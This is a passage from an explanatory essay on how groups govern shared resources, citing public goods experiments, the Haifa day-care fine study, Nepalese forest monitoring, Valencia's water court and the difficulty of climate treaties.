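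In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Most players chose the group without sanctions at first, but over time everyone moved to the group with sanctions, where they contributed heavily. The experiment had only 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven laboratories, and in five of them the result met all its criteria for a successful replication.

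These players could leave a group that disappointed them, which herders with one pasture cannot do. The experimenters also gave players the power to punish, so they didn't have to create it themselves. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) came closer to studying how people create an enforcer. They let players decide whether to set up a body that would penalise its own members for not contributing.

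The four-player game described earlier shows why this is difficult. Suppose three players bind themselves to contribute all their tokens and the fourth stays out. The three end with 24 tokens each, less the cost of the enforcer. If the enforcer is cheap, this is more than the 20 they would have without one, so self-interested players could accept the arrangement. But the outsider ends with 44. A player who dislikes being behind as much as the one in the earlier example (an α of 1) values his 24 tokens at only 17.3, so he would rather have no institution.

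Kosfeld and colleagues found that players often set up institutions and gained from them, but were reluctant to set one up when somebody could stay out and free ride. An earlier version of the paper, *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), concludes that people are willing and able to create institutions but follow principles that standard theory leaves out. A concern for fairness can therefore help a group of four, but it can also prevent three of them from making a bargain that would benefit them all.

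### When a fine becomes a price

Hume advised constitution-makers to treat everyone as a knave. Two studies published in 2000 suggest that this can make behaviour worse if most people are not knaves. In one, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the fine as the price of extra care.

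Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran games with villagers in rural Colombia, who decided how long to spend gathering firewood. Gathering more earned a player more but damaged everyone's water supply. Some groups could talk between rounds, while others faced a limit set from outside, with occasional inspections and a modest penalty. Villagers under the limit held back at first but soon chose more selfishly. They ended up worse off than those who could talk, although standard theory had predicted that the limit would help.

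Both studies show that a weak penalty can do worse than none, but they don't prove that penalties fail. A heavy fine would probably have made the parents arrive on time, and frequent inspections might have worked in Colombia. Törbel's fines for sending extra cows were substantial, but fines in the lasting institutions Ostrom studied were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker could gain, and most people still kept the rules. The difference from the two studies may be that the users made the rules themselves and chose the people who enforced them. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found that people cooperate less when a punisher profits, but the watchmen of Törbel and Hirano, who also profited, answered to their neighbours.

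Some recent theories also include legitimacy. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, describes a theory in which cooperation can be the rational choice when people accept an institution as legitimate and feel that they belong together. Fines could change an egoist's calculation, but he would have no reason to care who imposed them.

Officials also fail because they know too little. At Dhulikhel in Nepal, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from the forest. The villagers had customarily gathered leaf litter for their animals' bedding and fallen twigs for fuel, neither of which threatened the trees. Few people obeyed the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure. In a second Nepalese forest, the users hired and paid two watchmen themselves and checked their work. Cox and colleagues cite the two forests as evidence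 that monitors should answer to the people who depend on the forest. With only two cases, other differences may explain part of the result. Even with excellent guards, the ban would have been a poor rule because it prohibited harmless uses.

### From a pasture to the atmosphere

Self-government has worked for groups much larger than a village. Farmers near Valencia in Spain irrigate some 16,000 hectares from one river. The farmers on each of seven canals elect an officer, and the seven officers meet as a court on Thursdays outside the cathedral. They fine offenders on the spot under the rules of the offender's canal, and that canal's officer takes no part in the judgment. Each farmer therefore deals mostly with his own canal, and only seven people need to coordinate the whole system.

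The scheme works only if farmers can measure the river and somebody can shut the canals. Nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere for continuing to burn coal, and drivers on one continent are unlikely to meet the farmers whose crops fail on another. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* reports the criticism that Ostrom derived her principles from small-scale commons and neglected more complex systems. Cox and colleagues did not test this criticism, though they think that sharing costs fairly and having ways to settle disputes would matter at any scale.

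Goodwill does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the 2026 study of 125 countries, most people gave up money so that the researchers would donate to fight global warming. But each person made only one choice, and the researchers guaranteed what cooperation would achieve. Reducing emissions takes decades, and citizens have to trust that foreign governments they cannot vote out will keep their promises.

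Hardin's remedy is no easier to apply, because no sovereign has authority over states. Kosfeld and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, as an example of an institution that members create to enforce cooperation. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Their experiment suggests that such treaties are fragile because people resist binding themselves while others stay out, even when doing so would benefit them.

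Private ownership works little better at this scale. A government can issue a limited number of permits to pollute and let companies trade them, as the United States did to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations. Trading puts a price on each tonne emitted, but only because a state measures emissions and punishes companies that cheat. For carbon dioxide, every large emitter would need a government willing to enforce permits this way, and each government would want some assurance that the others were doing the same.

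States therefore have to do at home what no village could do, while bargaining with one another much as villagers do. Agreement is possible because there are fewer than two hundred states, and they can monitor one another's power stations more easily than a town can monitor its taxpayers' cellars. But a government that keeps its promise may still lose the next election to a party that doesn't want to keep it.

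Outside authority is also necessary on a smaller scale when a group governs itself in a way that harms outsiders. The herders of one valley may agree unanimously to wash their sheep in a stream that supplies the next village with drinking water. Even if the herders have clear boundaries, honest watchmen and fair penalties, the villagers will need a court that the herders do not control.
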